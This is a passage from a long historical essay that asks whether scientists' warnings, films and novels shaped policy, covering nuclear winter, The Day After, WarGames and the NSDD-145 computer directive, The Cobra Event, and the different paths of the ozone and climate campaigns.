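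The forecast that most damaged Sagan's standing concerned the Gulf War. When Iraqi forces set fire to more than 600 Kuwaiti oil wells in early 1991, he warned that the smoke might rise high enough to disrupt farming across much of South Asia. The smoke darkened the sky at noon and cooled the Gulf region by several degrees, but little of it reached the stratosphere and Asian harvests were not disrupted. Sagan admitted the mistake in his book *The Demon-Haunted World*. The episode was a fair test of whether smoke from scattered oil fires lifts itself into the stratosphere. It is weaker evidence about burning cities, where thousands of fires could merge into a firestorm with a much stronger updraught.

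Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, reports that scientists largely agree that a great deal of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the whole planet, but still disagree about whether city fires would send it that high. Since 2007, university researchers have published new models in which even a war between India and Pakistan causes harmful cooling, while scientists at the American weapons laboratories have mostly found milder effects. Ross attributes the difference partly to the laboratories' interest in nuclear weapons. That can't be the whole explanation, since a team at Livermore, one of those laboratories, predicted severe cooling in 1983, before the subject was famous.

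*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) is the report of a National Academies committee that Congress requested in the defence act for fiscal year 2021. The committee did no modelling of its own and did not say how cold the world would become. It found large uncertainties at every step, from how much of a modern city would burn to how rain would remove the soot. It also criticised many earlier studies for assuming tens of thousands of powerful warheads, far more than countries have today. The largest scenario it suggested for future models has 2,000 warheads, compared with about 10,400 explosions in the main TTAPS case.

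The United Nations is conducting a second review. The General Assembly set up a scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war in December 2024, and its 21 experts first met in September 2025. The panel is due to report in 2027, according to the UN disarmament office's web page *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. Its deputy chairman, Masao Tomonaga, a doctor who survived the bombing of Nagasaki, told The Japan Times that its members hoped to influence the nuclear states "through the power of science". Sagan had the same hope, but the panel will publish its evidence and its warning together.

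### Other campaigns and the two leaders

Admirers credit nuclear winter with more than hearings and research grants. In 2016 the public radio programme The World suggested that belief in the theory had helped prevent nuclear war. Admirers usually point out that Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, Soviet leader from March 1985, both spoke of it and then signed a disarmament treaty in 1987. But other campaigns were also pressing the two leaders in those years.

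The largest antinuclear campaign in the United States was the nuclear freeze movement, which grew from a 1980 proposal by the arms control researcher Randall Forsberg. It asked both superpowers to stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons, a demand simple enough to put on a ballot. As many as a million people rallied in New York in June 1982, and the House of Representatives passed a nonbinding freeze resolution in May 1983. Both came before Sagan's *Parade* article, so nuclear winter gave an existing movement a new argument. Sagan supported the freeze.

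Doctors also campaigned against nuclear war. In 1980 the cardiologists Bernard Lown, an American, and Yevgeny Chazov, a Soviet, helped found International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War. Its members argued that no health service could cope after a nuclear attack, and it won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985. Chazov had treated Soviet leaders, which gave the physicians access to the Kremlin that did not depend on public opinion. If Gorbachev's fear of nuclear war grew in these years, it is very hard to separate their influence from Sagan's.

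Reagan had heard of nuclear winter by February 1984, when Neil Kinnock, the leader of Britain's Labour Party, raised it at the White House. Reagan acknowledged that it was "theoretically possible", according to the record in Burr. A year later he went further in public. He recalled the famines that followed the eruption of Tambora and asked what a whole nuclear exchange would do if one volcano could do that. He also said that reputable scientists expected such a war to end in "no victory for anyone".

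This is good evidence that the warning reached Reagan and influenced how he spoke about nuclear war, but poor evidence that it changed his aims. He had already said in April 1982 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and he announced his plan for a missile shield in March 1983. *President Reagan's Legacy and U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (Lettow, 2006) describes his efforts to eliminate the possibility of nuclear war. Only weeks after Reagan's public remark about nuclear winter, Weinberger told Congress that policy could stay as it was.

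The case that the campaign influenced Gorbachev is stronger, but it rests mostly on his later statements. Smithsonian magazine reports that he named Sagan to Reagan in 1988 as a major influence on ending nuclear proliferation. In a 2000 interview, he said that Russian and American models of nuclear winter had been "a great stimulus" to act. He had no obvious need to credit an American astronomer, but he made both statements after the 1987 treaty, and by 2000 he was leading an environmental organisation, to which a story about climate science would appeal.

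In December 1984, before Gorbachev took office, however, American intelligence analysts judged that Soviet research on nuclear winter was derivative, that the government used it mainly for propaganda, and that it would not change Soviet weapons policy. They also admitted that the leaders' private views "are not known" (The Black Vault, *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter*, 1984). The analysts could not foresee Gorbachev, so their forecast is weak evidence about him. But it does show that Soviet officials praised the theory when it suited them, so the officials' public statements are hard to rely on.

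The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987, eliminated a class of American and Soviet missiles. In 1981, two years before the public heard of nuclear winter, the United States had proposed eliminating them. The treaty became possible when Gorbachev agreed in February 1987 to negotiate on these missiles separately from missile defence. He had reasons besides nuclear winter to want an agreement, including the American missiles that had been arriving in Europe since late 1983, the cost of the arms race and the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986.

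The treaty's terms also don't look like a response to Sagan. The treaty removed only a few percent of the superpowers' warheads and left arsenals far above the threshold he had proposed, still large enough to burn every large city on Earth. Nuclear winter may have strengthened Gorbachev's wish to end the arms race, but it does not explain why he began with these missiles.

### What the archives could settle

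Historians have mostly treated nuclear winter as a political movement with little lasting importance, but Paul Rubinson argues that the theory influenced the American debate about nuclear weapons, even though scientists and politicians fought over it, and that it also resonated in the Soviet Union. The two positions are closer than they sound, because a theory can shape a debate without changing a decision. Rubinson is persuasive about the debate, since Sagan obliged the Pentagon to discuss nuclear war's effects on the climate and gave opponents of nuclear war a new reason to say that nobody could win one. But no document now public shows that the American or Soviet government gave up a weapon or a target because of nuclear winter.

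On the American side, the Reagan Library's *Nuclear Winter or the Effects of a Nuclear War* (2021) lists folders from Keyworth and the National Security Council's Soviet specialists, though some pages may still be withheld. Briefings or drafts in these folders might show whether Reagan's advisers used the theory in setting his negotiating position or only in preparing answers to critics. The Pentagon sent Congress a second report in 1986, which is not publicly available. Targeting instructions from the later 1980s would show whether planners ever spared a city to avoid the smoke.

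The more important papers are probably in Moscow. The best evidence would be Politburo minutes, Gorbachev's notes or briefings from Soviet scientists, written before February 1987, in which someone gives the climate as a reason to accept fewer missiles. If the papers on that decision discuss the missiles in Europe, the economy and Chernobyl but not the climate, Gorbachev's later tributes to Sagan would look more like courtesy.

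## Can a film or novel change what governments do?

Three weeks after Sagan's first *Parade* article on nuclear winter, ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. Antinuclear campaigners hoped it would turn viewers against the arms race, and the White House feared it would. President Reagan had already watched it in private. A drama can therefore influence a government by changing the minds of a mass audience, which then puts pressure on officials, or by alarming one person with the power to give orders. Polls can test for the first effect, but evidence for the second has to come from diaries, memos and drafts.

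### The audience for *The Day After*

*The Day After* follows farmers, doctors and airmen through a nuclear attack and the radiation sickness afterwards. About 100 million people watched it on 20 November 1983, making it the most-watched television film up to that time, according to Overpeck's *'Remember! It's Only a Movie!'* (2012). The media scholar David Craig argues in GBH's *Forty Years After 'The Day After'* (2023) that a fictional film could reach more people than news programmes about the arms race did.

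Nuclear freeze campaigners organised viewing parties, discussion guides and vigils around the broadcast. One of them boasted that ABC was "doing a $7 million advertising job for our issue". Unlike many warnings, the film was accompanied by an organised movement with a simple proposal for alarmed viewers to support.

*The Day After* barely moved opinion on policy. *Before and After The Day After* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) reports nationwide telephone surveys from the evening of the broadcast, some taken before the film and some after. The film did not transform people's views of armaments or nuclear war, and messages to Congress, the White House and antinuclear groups showed no new movement against nuclear weapons. The one surprising change was that people rallied to Reagan. It may have helped that his Secretary of State, George Shultz, said on ABC straight after the film that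 preventing such a war was already American policy, though some people may have answered the survey before they heard him.

Support for a freeze also had little room to grow. As many as eight in ten Americans already favoured one in 1982, but about as many doubted that the Soviet Union would honour it. A film about the horror of nuclear war could not settle that doubt. Overpeck cites a George Washington University poll in which support for the freeze was the same after the broadcast as before.

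Questions about people's feelings and intentions gave different results. In *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) surveyed the same people two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. In the second survey, nuclear war was more on their minds, and they were more likely to say they would take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had seen the film. But they were less confident that their own actions could help prevent a war, and had less desire to survive one.

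That is close to what Witte's theory of fear appeals would predict for a message that presents a large threat but no convincing way to avoid it. A study of American high school seniors that Powell describes suggests that worry and hopelessness may affect political engagement differently. Students who often worried about nuclear war tended to be more interested in government, while those who thought humanity was unlikely to survive tended to be less interested and to avoid taking part. These are only correlations, and the study did not test the film.

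Many of the changes that Schofield and Pavelchak measured also appeared in people who had not watched the film. The two researchers attribute this to the film's publicity, which had filled newspapers for weeks. Another possible cause is the intense coverage of the first new American missiles, which reached West Germany three days after the broadcast. Without a group that missed both the publicity and the missile news, the survey can't separate their effects.

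### Climate films

Roland Emmerich's *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), in which global warming shuts down ocean currents and brings on a sudden ice age, had a smaller audience but clearer effects on its viewers. *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (Leiserowitz, 2004) surveyed Americans a few weeks after the film's release. Of those who had seen it, 83 percent were somewhat or very concerned about global warming, compared with 72 percent of those who had not. Viewers were also more inclined to act on the problem and treat it as a political priority.

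People who were already worried may have been more likely to see the film, and although Leiserowitz controlled for differences such as political views, that can't entirely rule out the problem. Only about a tenth of American adults saw the film in cinemas, and he found no sign that it shifted national opinion. An 11-point difference in a tenth of the population would move the national figure by about one point, which an ordinary poll could not detect.

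Al Gore's documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* (2006) is a better test because researchers measured what people did as well as what they said. *An Inconvenient Truth Increases Knowledge, Concern, and Willingness to Reduce Greenhouse Gases* (Nolan, 2010) found all three effects straight after viewing. But when Nolan followed up with some of the viewers a month later, their willingness had not led them to act.

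Jacobsen (2011), in *The Al Gore Effect*, used sales records for carbon offsets, which are payments that fund emissions cuts elsewhere. In the two months after the release of *An Inconvenient Truth*, purchases rose by 50 percent in areas within ten miles of a showing, relative to areas farther away. The two sets of areas had similar buying patterns at other times, so the film is a more likely cause than a lasting difference between, say, liberal cities and conservative countryside. Jacobsen found little evidence that people who bought an offset because of the film bought another a year later. An offset is also a private, one-time purchase that puts no pressure on a government, and the number of buyers was small to begin with.

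In the satire *Don't Look Up* (2021), politicians and broadcasters ignore two astronomers who have found a comet heading for Earth. The director, Adam McKay, meant the comet to stand for climate change, and the film starred Leonardo DiCaprio, whose 2016 Oscar speech had led people to search for information on the subject. The firmest data on the film measure attention. Netflix recorded about 152 million hours of viewing in one week, then a record for one of its films and equal to roughly 66 million complete viewings. Viewing hours don't measure whether the audience connected the comet with climate change or wanted a different policy afterwards. Viewers could also enjoy the film as mockery of politicians they already disliked.

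### What Reagan wrote in his diary

Stronger claims for fiction's influence concern presidents. Reagan watched the film *The Day After* at Camp David on 10 October 1983 and wrote in that day's *Diary Entry* (Reagan, 1983) that it was "very effective" and "left me greatly depressed". Craig (2023), in a work also titled *The Day After*, links this to the "Reagan reversal", which is what some historians call his turn towards a more conciliatory policy on the Soviet Union. Craig says that the film's effects made the world safer than it had been for decades.

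People who quote Reagan's diary often leave out the next part, where he wrote that his own reaction was "our having to do all we can to have a deterrent" and to see that there was never a nuclear war. Deterrence was already his policy. On 18 November, two days before the broadcast, he described the film as "'anti-nuke' propaganda" and planned to "take it over" as an argument for carrying on as before.

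The same entry contains two better explanations for a softer line on Moscow, and Reagan did not connect the film with either. He had talked with Shultz about gathering a few experts on the Soviet Union to help open channels to its leaders. He thought those leaders were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone should tell them America had no such intention. He also had a "most sobering" briefing on the actual plan for nuclear war, which he had requested in October 1981, long before he could have seen the film.

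Reagan's fear of nuclear war also predated *WarGames*. He said in April 1982 that such a war must never be fought. His former press aide Mark Weinberg, in MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan*, says that Reagan formed his views on nuclear weapons well before he saw any film at Camp David. Weinberg has a reason to defend Reagan against the charge that Hollywood made his policy, but the dates support Weinberg's account.

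Reagan went ahead with deploying missiles in Europe. According to Overpeck's summary of his memoirs, Reagan was alarmed by the film and by officers who thought a nuclear war could be won, and he linked that alarm to his order to speed up research on missile defence. If that is right, the policy most closely connected with the film was one the freeze movement opposed. In The Open University's *'Can anybody hear us?'* (2023), the historian Luc-André Brunet considers it an exaggeration to say the film changed the course of the Cold War, though he counts it as one of many factors in the reversal. The film probably strengthened a dread Reagan already felt, but nothing in the diary suggests that it gave him a new aim.

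### *WarGames* and the computer directive

On 4 June 1983, four months before he saw *The Day After*, Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film released the previous day in which a teenager hacks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. The following Wednesday, at a meeting about arms talks, he described the plot to his advisers and 16 members of Congress, then asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" Kaplan (2016), in *'WarGames' and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, reconstructs the episode from interviews and Reagan Library documents.

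A week later Vessey told Reagan that "the problem is much worse than you think". After 15 months, a series of studies and memos led to National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), which Reagan signed on 17 September 1984. The directive, *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), bound federal agencies and covered computers as well as communications lines. Kaplan considers it the first national policy on reducing the vulnerability of computers.

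This is a much better case than *The Day After* because the film led the president to ask a specific question in front of witnesses, and a named official had to answer it. But Vessey could answer within a week only because specialists already knew the answer. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had warned in 1967 that anyone with the right skills could break into a network that people used from unprotected locations. Donald Latham, the Pentagon official who drafted both the answer and the directive, was a friend of Ware's. He had also been an analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA), which was itself breaking into Soviet and Chinese communications.

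The government also had an older policy to build on. Soviet agents had been intercepting American telephone calls sent by microwave, and in the 1970s President Ford ordered better protection for government and defence contractors' lines (Landau, 2014, *Under the Radar*). An undated White House draft of NSDD-145 cancels PD-24, an existing directive on protecting telecommunications, but continues its programmes and merges its committees into new ones. According to the draft, new technology was erasing the distinction between telecommunications and computing. That was a good reason to revise the old policy whether or not Reagan had seen a film.

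*WarGames* therefore very probably hastened the directive and led the president to back it. It is harder to judge whether officials would have extended the old policy to computers without the film. The case for crediting the film would be considerably weaker if papers from the spring of 1983 showed that a revision was already under way, and stronger if a complete set of files contained no such papers.

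The film reached Reagan through Lawrence Lasker, one of its two writers, who had known the Reagans since childhood, when they came to his parents' dinner parties and watched films there. Shortly before the release, he spotted Nancy Reagan in a motorcade on a Los Angeles freeway, signalled that he would call her, and arranged the screening the next day. Few scientists with a warning have a family friend in the White House, so this case is a poor guide to how quickly other films might reach a president.

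The directive put the NSA in charge of protecting civilian and private computers as well as military ones. Jack Brooks, a Texas congressman concerned about civil liberties, objected to giving a foreign intelligence agency that role, and Congress passed his bill to override the directive. Agencies put at least part of the directive into practice before Congress narrowed it. MEL Magazine reports that privacy concerns kept its main committee from ever forming, but the steering group above that committee approved a *Policy for Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* for government systems.

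*WarGames* also worked through its mass audience. According to research by Stephanie Schulte, cited in *Is this a game, or is it real?*, every major American news organisation asked officials whether the plot could really happen. Congressional committees watched clips from the film while considering the first federal laws against hacking. The technology lawyer Kevin Bankston calls those provisions, introduced in 1984, the predecessors of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Congress also had evidence from a real case that the danger existed. In the summer of 1983 the FBI caught the 414s, a group of young hackers from Milwaukee who had broken into dozens of systems, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory.

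### Clinton and *The Cobra Event*

The best-known example of a novel said to have influenced policy is Richard Preston's *The Cobra Event* (1997), in which a terrorist releases a genetically engineered virus in New York. The *New York Times* reported in April 1998 that President Bill Clinton was so alarmed by the book that he asked intelligence experts to assess whether its plot was credible. That month he discussed germ weapons with a group of scientists that included the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. In May he announced plans to stockpile medicines and improve the detection of outbreaks, and he soon asked Congress for $294 million more to prepare for chemical and biological attacks.

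Clinton asked officials whether a story could come true, as Reagan had asked Vessey, and funding followed. But the government had already begun preparing for such attacks. After the Aum Shinrikyo sect released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in March 1995, Clinton issued a directive on terrorism that covered weapons of mass destruction, and in 1996 Congress paid for training in American cities. In December 1997 the Pentagon announced that it would vaccinate all its troops against anthrax. Lederberg had been warning officials about biological weapons for decades.

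The novel most plausibly explains Clinton's personal interest, and perhaps the speed of the new request. It does not explain the request's contents, since specialists had been recommending stockpiles and disease surveillance. Preston had interviewed many of those specialists for the book, so Clinton was partly getting their advice through the novel. Minutes of the April meeting, or notes from the intelligence review, might show how much the plot affected his request.

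### *A House of Dynamite* and *The AI Doc*

Kathryn Bigelow's *A House of Dynamite* (2025) shows the American government responding to a single nuclear missile of unknown origin heading for Chicago. The interceptors miss, and an official learns that their chances were little better than a coin toss. Netflix counted about 22 million views in the first three days. On 16 October, before the film reached Netflix, the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency wrote an internal memo to prepare officials to respond to it. In the memo, which Bloomberg obtained, the agency said its interceptors had been 100 percent accurate in tests for more than a decade.

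The two figures are less contradictory than they look, because the agency was counting only its recent tests. It had run four since 2014, and all succeeded. Over the system's whole history, interceptors have hit their targets in a little over half of the tests. The crews also knew roughly what to expect in these tests, which they would not in a surprise attack.

The memo is good evidence that the film reached officials, but they treated it as a public relations problem. It proposes no change to missile defence or to the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, which is central to the last part of the film. After seeing interceptors miss, some viewers may decide that missile defence is a waste of money, and others that the country should buy more of it. Nobody appears to have published a before-and-after survey that would show which view became more common.

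Evidence on *The AI Doc* (2026), a documentary about the possible dangers of advanced AI, is thinner still. No public record yet ties a government decision to the film. Its trailer had 5.8 million YouTube views by April 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, but that count is not evidence of how many of those viewers saw the film, whether they changed their minds, or whether any official watched it.

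### What scientists gain and lose as advisers

Films need scientists mainly to make their plots believable. The *WarGames* screenwriters worried that the military would keep its computers off public telephone lines, so they asked Ware, who had helped design software for the real military computer. He told them that some officers left a connection open so that they could work from home at weekends, and the film used that detail to explain the break-in. Ware's warning had made little headway inside the Defense Department for 16 years before it reached the president through the film.

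David Kirby, who wrote *Lab Coats in Hollywood*, found that many scientists work on films in the hope of frightening the public into supporting their causes, which he calls "The WarGames Effect". The virologist Ian Lipkin advised on the pandemic film *Contagion* for that reason, and the advisers on the asteroid films of 1998 wanted people to stop laughing at the idea of an impact. Kirby compares such films to the Ghost of Christmas Future because they show viewers a terrible future and that they have the power to prevent it. *The Day After* largely left out the power to prevent it, and its viewers came away feeling less able to help.

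In return, advisers give up control of the message, since producers must consider advertisers, budgets and running times. ABC's writer relied on medical and disarmament groups and on government studies of nuclear weapons, but the network removed a reference to the American missiles going to Europe, the most immediate policy dispute of the time. A closing caption acknowledged that a real attack would probably be worse than the one on screen. The filmmakers did, however, refuse the Defense Department's offer to cooperate only if the script blamed the Soviet Union for the war.

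Exaggeration can do more harm than omission. In *The Day After Tomorrow*, New York freezes within days because of a change in ocean circulation that scientists expect to take decades or longer. Lowe and colleagues (2006), in *Does Tomorrow Ever Come?*, questioned British cinema-goers and found that the film made them more anxious about climate change but less inclined to believe that it would cause extreme events. Viewers had trouble telling the science from the fiction, and some apparently discounted the real danger along with the invented one.

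Not every inaccuracy has this effect. The *WarGames* set designers built a war room far grander than the real one, which the writers had toured and found dull, but nobody thought worse of Ware's warning because of it. Reagan had asked whether someone could really break into the military's most sensitive computers, and the film was accurate about that.

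## Why did ozone warnings bring faster action than climate warnings?

In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1988 the climate scientist James Hansen told the US Senate that carbon dioxide and similar gases were already warming the planet. Both warnings concerned invisible changes to the atmosphere, and in both cases scientists went to Congress and the press. Governments agreed to cut CFCs 13 years after the chemists' warning, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. Carbon dioxide emissions are still close to their record high 38 years after Hansen's testimony.

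### One chlorine atom, many ozone molecules

CFCs suited spray cans because they react with almost nothing, which is also why they last. In 1973, F. Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, and a younger colleague, Mario Molina, set out to learn what happened to the gases after people released them (Rowland, 1987). They worked out that the gases would survive for 50 to 150 years on average. The gases eventually drift into the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms.

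A chlorine atom from a CFC destroys an ozone molecule by pulling away one of its three oxygen atoms. When the chlorine then meets a loose oxygen atom, the two oxygen atoms join and the chlorine is free to attack more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction removes it. Ozone loss lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground, where it causes skin cancer and harms other living things. Because CFCs last so long, a government that waited for visible damage would have to live with it for decades.

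### The aerosol boycott

Rowland and Molina published their finding in *Nature* in June 1974, but it passed "almost unnoticed". In September they took five copies of a 150-page report to a meeting of the American Chemical Society, which held a press conference. National coverage followed, people asked for about 250 more copies within weeks, and by late October the National Academy of Sciences had convened a panel to judge how urgent the problem was. The science had hardly changed since June, so the publicity very probably put ozone on the agenda. But other research groups were reporting similar calculations that autumn and deserve some of the credit.

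The two chemists then decided they had to campaign for a ban on consumer products containing CFCs, according to UCI, their university. The industry fought back, and DuPont, the largest manufacturer, said in a full-page 1975 advertisement that more facts were needed before "a valuable industry is hypothesized out of existence", according to EIA's *The man who helped alert the world to a looming disaster*.

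Shoppers boycotted aerosol sprays before the facts were established. The podcast Your Planet, Your Health links the boycott to an October 1974 episode of the sitcom *All in the Family*, in which a character told his wife that her hairspray could destroy the ozone layer. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who compared the ozone and climate treaties in 2007, says Americans cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. A recession may explain part of the fall, and some manufacturers were already changing to cheaper propellants. But in June 1975 the household products company Johnson Wax stopped using CFCs and advertised the change, which suggests it thought customers cared.

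Anyone could join the boycott at once by buying a roll-on deodorant or a pump spray, while most warnings about catastrophe offer no such immediate step. Fear appeals are more persuasive when they come with this kind of remedy. Switching was also cheap, and it made a real difference because aerosols then accounted for about half of the world's CFC use.

Federal regulators were slower. The National Academy delayed its main report in 1976 because new chemistry suggested the danger might be smaller, and the *Observer* announced that the aerosol scare "may be over". When the report appeared, it was so equivocal that the *New York Times* said the Academy had recommended a curb on aerosols while the *Washington Post* said it had opposed a ban, according to New Statesman (2012). Regulators still announced a phase-out within weeks, and in 1978 they banned CFCs in nearly all American aerosols. Canada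 and some Scandinavian countries also imposed bans. Western Oregon University's *International Agreements on CFC Usage* points out that these governments acted on predictions, before anyone had measured any ozone loss.

### From stall to treaty

After the American ban, many people thought the problem was over, and pressure on the government eased, much as it did after the 1963 treaty moved nuclear tests underground. CFC use in refrigeration, air conditioning, foam and electronics kept growing, and by the mid-1980s world production was roughly back to its 1974 level.

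The scientific estimates also became less alarming. In 1979 the National Academy estimated that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 16 percent of the ozone layer. It lowered the figure to between 5 and 9 percent in 1982, and to between 2 and 4 percent in 1984. President Reagan's first appointees at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) dropped plans for wider controls, and DuPont stopped looking for substitutes. Diplomats kept negotiating, but the convention they signed in Vienna in March 1985 contained no limits on CFCs.

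Two months later, three British scientists reported that the ozone over their Antarctic station had been falling steeply every spring. Satellite data confirmed it, and Rowland, writing in 1987, put the loss at up to 50 percent in October over about six million square miles. Neither he nor Molina had predicted anything like this. In the Antarctic winter, strong winds trap very cold air over the continent, and clouds form in the stratosphere. Reactions on the cloud particles convert chlorine from harmless compounds into forms that destroy ozone rapidly when sunlight returns.

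On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Scientists had not yet established that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole, and the negotiators deliberately left the hole out of their calculations, according to Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation. But they must still have had it in mind, and it made a low estimate of future ozone loss much less reassuring.

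The industry began to change its position a year before the treaty. In September 1986 an American association of CFC producers and users accepted limits on growth if they applied worldwide. A lawsuit by an environmental group had forced the EPA to set a date for deciding on new domestic rules, so American companies faced possible controls that their foreign competitors would escape. DuPont also thought it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them.

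In early March 1988, DuPont was still refusing to stop making CFCs. On 15 March a NASA report showed that ozone levels above the United States had fallen by 2.3 percent between 1969 and 1987, and by up to 6.2 percent in winter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ozone Warning*. Nine days later DuPont announced it would phase out CFCs. The new measurements explain that timing much better than any celebrity or campaign does. Governments then tightened the Montreal Protocol several times, and industrial countries ended nearly all CFC production by 1996.

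### How much the public contributed

New Statesman argues that the discovery of the ozone hole, rather than scientists' careful arguments, got CFCs banned. This can't be right about the American aerosol ban, which came seven years before the discovery. The argument is more persuasive about the 1987 Montreal Protocol. By then the boycott was long over, and the people who shaped the agreement were mostly diplomats, EPA officials, government scientists and executives. On this view, the treaty came about mainly through expert channels, and public pressure was a minor cause.

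The boycott may still have changed what those people wanted. It removed the largest American use of CFCs early and showed that companies could replace the gases without ruining themselves. After the ban, a worldwide limit would hurt American producers less than European ones, because the Americans had given up their aerosol market and the Europeans had kept theirs. Countries where aerosols had become a public issue, including the United States, Canada and Sweden, pressed for strict controls, while Britain and France, where the public showed little interest, resisted them until late in the negotiations.

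This pattern is consistent with the argument of the boycott's defenders, but Britain and France also had chemical companies that exported CFCs, which would explain their resistance regardless of public opinion. European cabinet papers and the companies' records could show whether public opinion or CFC exports mattered more.

Publicity may have mattered again near the end. In May 1987 newspapers reported that Donald Hodel, Reagan's interior secretary, preferred hats, sunglasses and sun cream to a treaty. Cartoonists and members of Congress ridiculed the idea, and weeks later Reagan approved a strong negotiating position. The ridicule probably made Hodel's view harder to support, but other advisers had already been pressing Reagan to approve a strong position, and he had recently had skin cancers removed from his nose. Public pressure therefore looks like a major cause of the aerosol ban and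 a smaller, indirect cause of the treaty.

### The ozone layer today

By November 2026 countries had phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the UN's Ozone Secretariat. If current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. These dates come from a 2022 scientific assessment summarised in the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The full text of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

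A single year is weak evidence about this recovery. The 2025 hole was among the least severe in over two decades (WMO, 2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years. NOAA (2026), the American atmospheric agency, attributes the larger hole to unusually strong polar winds. Its scientists still expect recovery later this century, and estimate that the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if chlorine and bromine had been at their 2000 levels.

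The treaty exempts substances that factories use as ingredients for other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5 percent would leak. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) puts the leakage at about 3.6 percent and finds that the use of these ingredients grew by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). At current rates, the leaks could delay recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years.

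### Hansen's testimony

Scientists who worried about the climate were slower to ask for anything costly. According to Weart, a few had warned the public and officials by 1960, but for decades they asked only for better-funded and better-coordinated research. Climate became a public dispute in 1983, when the EPA predicted dangerous effects from fossil fuels and the Reagan administration attacked the agency's report.

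Hansen, who ran a NASA climate institute in New York, testified to a Senate committee in November 1987 and attracted little notice. He testified again on 23 June 1988, during a severe drought and with the temperature in Washington at about 37 °C. He said he was 99 percent confident that the recent warming was not a natural variation. The next day the *New York Times* reported on its front page that global warming had begun.

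Senator Timothy Wirth, who arranged the hearing, helped make it famous by saying years later that he had looked up which day was usually the hottest of the summer, and that his staff had left the windows open overnight so the air conditioning would fail. In 2015 he retracted the claim about the windows, saying he had learned it didn't happen. He had certainly wanted a summer hearing, but the drought was a coincidence. Hansen's message had changed much less than the weather since November, so the heat probably accounts for most of the difference in attention.

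About 58 percent of Americans had heard of the greenhouse effect by September 1988, up from roughly two in five earlier in the decade. George H. W. Bush, then running for president, promised to counter the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". A conference in Toronto, which opened four days after Hansen spoke, called for a 20 percent cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005.

Governments created the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) later that year to assess the science. The World Meteorological Organization had asked for such a body in 1987, before Hansen's testimony, which people often credit for the panel's creation. Expert meetings earlier in the decade are a better explanation. The testimony may have increased the new panel's influence by making politicians want its answers.

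In 1992 governments signed the UN climate convention in Rio de Janeiro. The treaty was legally binding, but its aim of returning industrial countries' emissions to their 1990 level by 2000 was not, largely because Bush's administration refused binding targets. Attention had produced an institution and a framework within four years, about as fast as the ozone negotiations had moved. But governments added binding limits to the Vienna convention in two and a half years, and those limits worked. They added some to the climate convention in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, but the United States never ratified it and developing countries had no targets. World carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose from about 23 billion tonnes in 1990 to about 38 billion in 2025.

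### Gore and Thunberg

Al Gore brought climate change far more attention than Hansen did. As vice president he flew to Kyoto to rescue the negotiations, but he reached his largest audience after leaving office, with the 2006 documentary *An Inconvenient Truth*. He shared the 2007 Nobel Peace Prize with the IPCC.

The share of Americans who saw solid evidence that the Earth was warming then fell from 77 percent in early 2007 to 57 percent in October 2009, according to Pew Research Center polls. Among Republicans, it fell from 62 to 35 percent. In 2009 the House of Representatives narrowly passed a bill to cap emissions, but the Senate never voted on it. American emissions still fell by more than a tenth between 2007 and 2012, mainly because of the recession and because cheap natural gas replaced coal.

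Gore isn't to blame for all of this. The financial crisis gave people more urgent worries, and opponents of the bill campaigned hard against it. He had also seen the danger of becoming a party symbol, so his organisation paid for a 2008 advertisement in which the Democrat Nancy Pelosi and the Republican Newt Gingrich agreed that the country must act, though Gingrich later called his appearance the dumbest thing he had done in years.

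Greta Thunberg, who had no political party, began a school strike outside the Swedish parliament in August 2018, aged 15. By September 2019, millions of people were joining climate strikes around the world. Unlike Leonardo DiCaprio after his Oscar speech, she had an organised movement that could keep up the pressure for months. She mostly declined to propose policies and told politicians to listen to the scientists.

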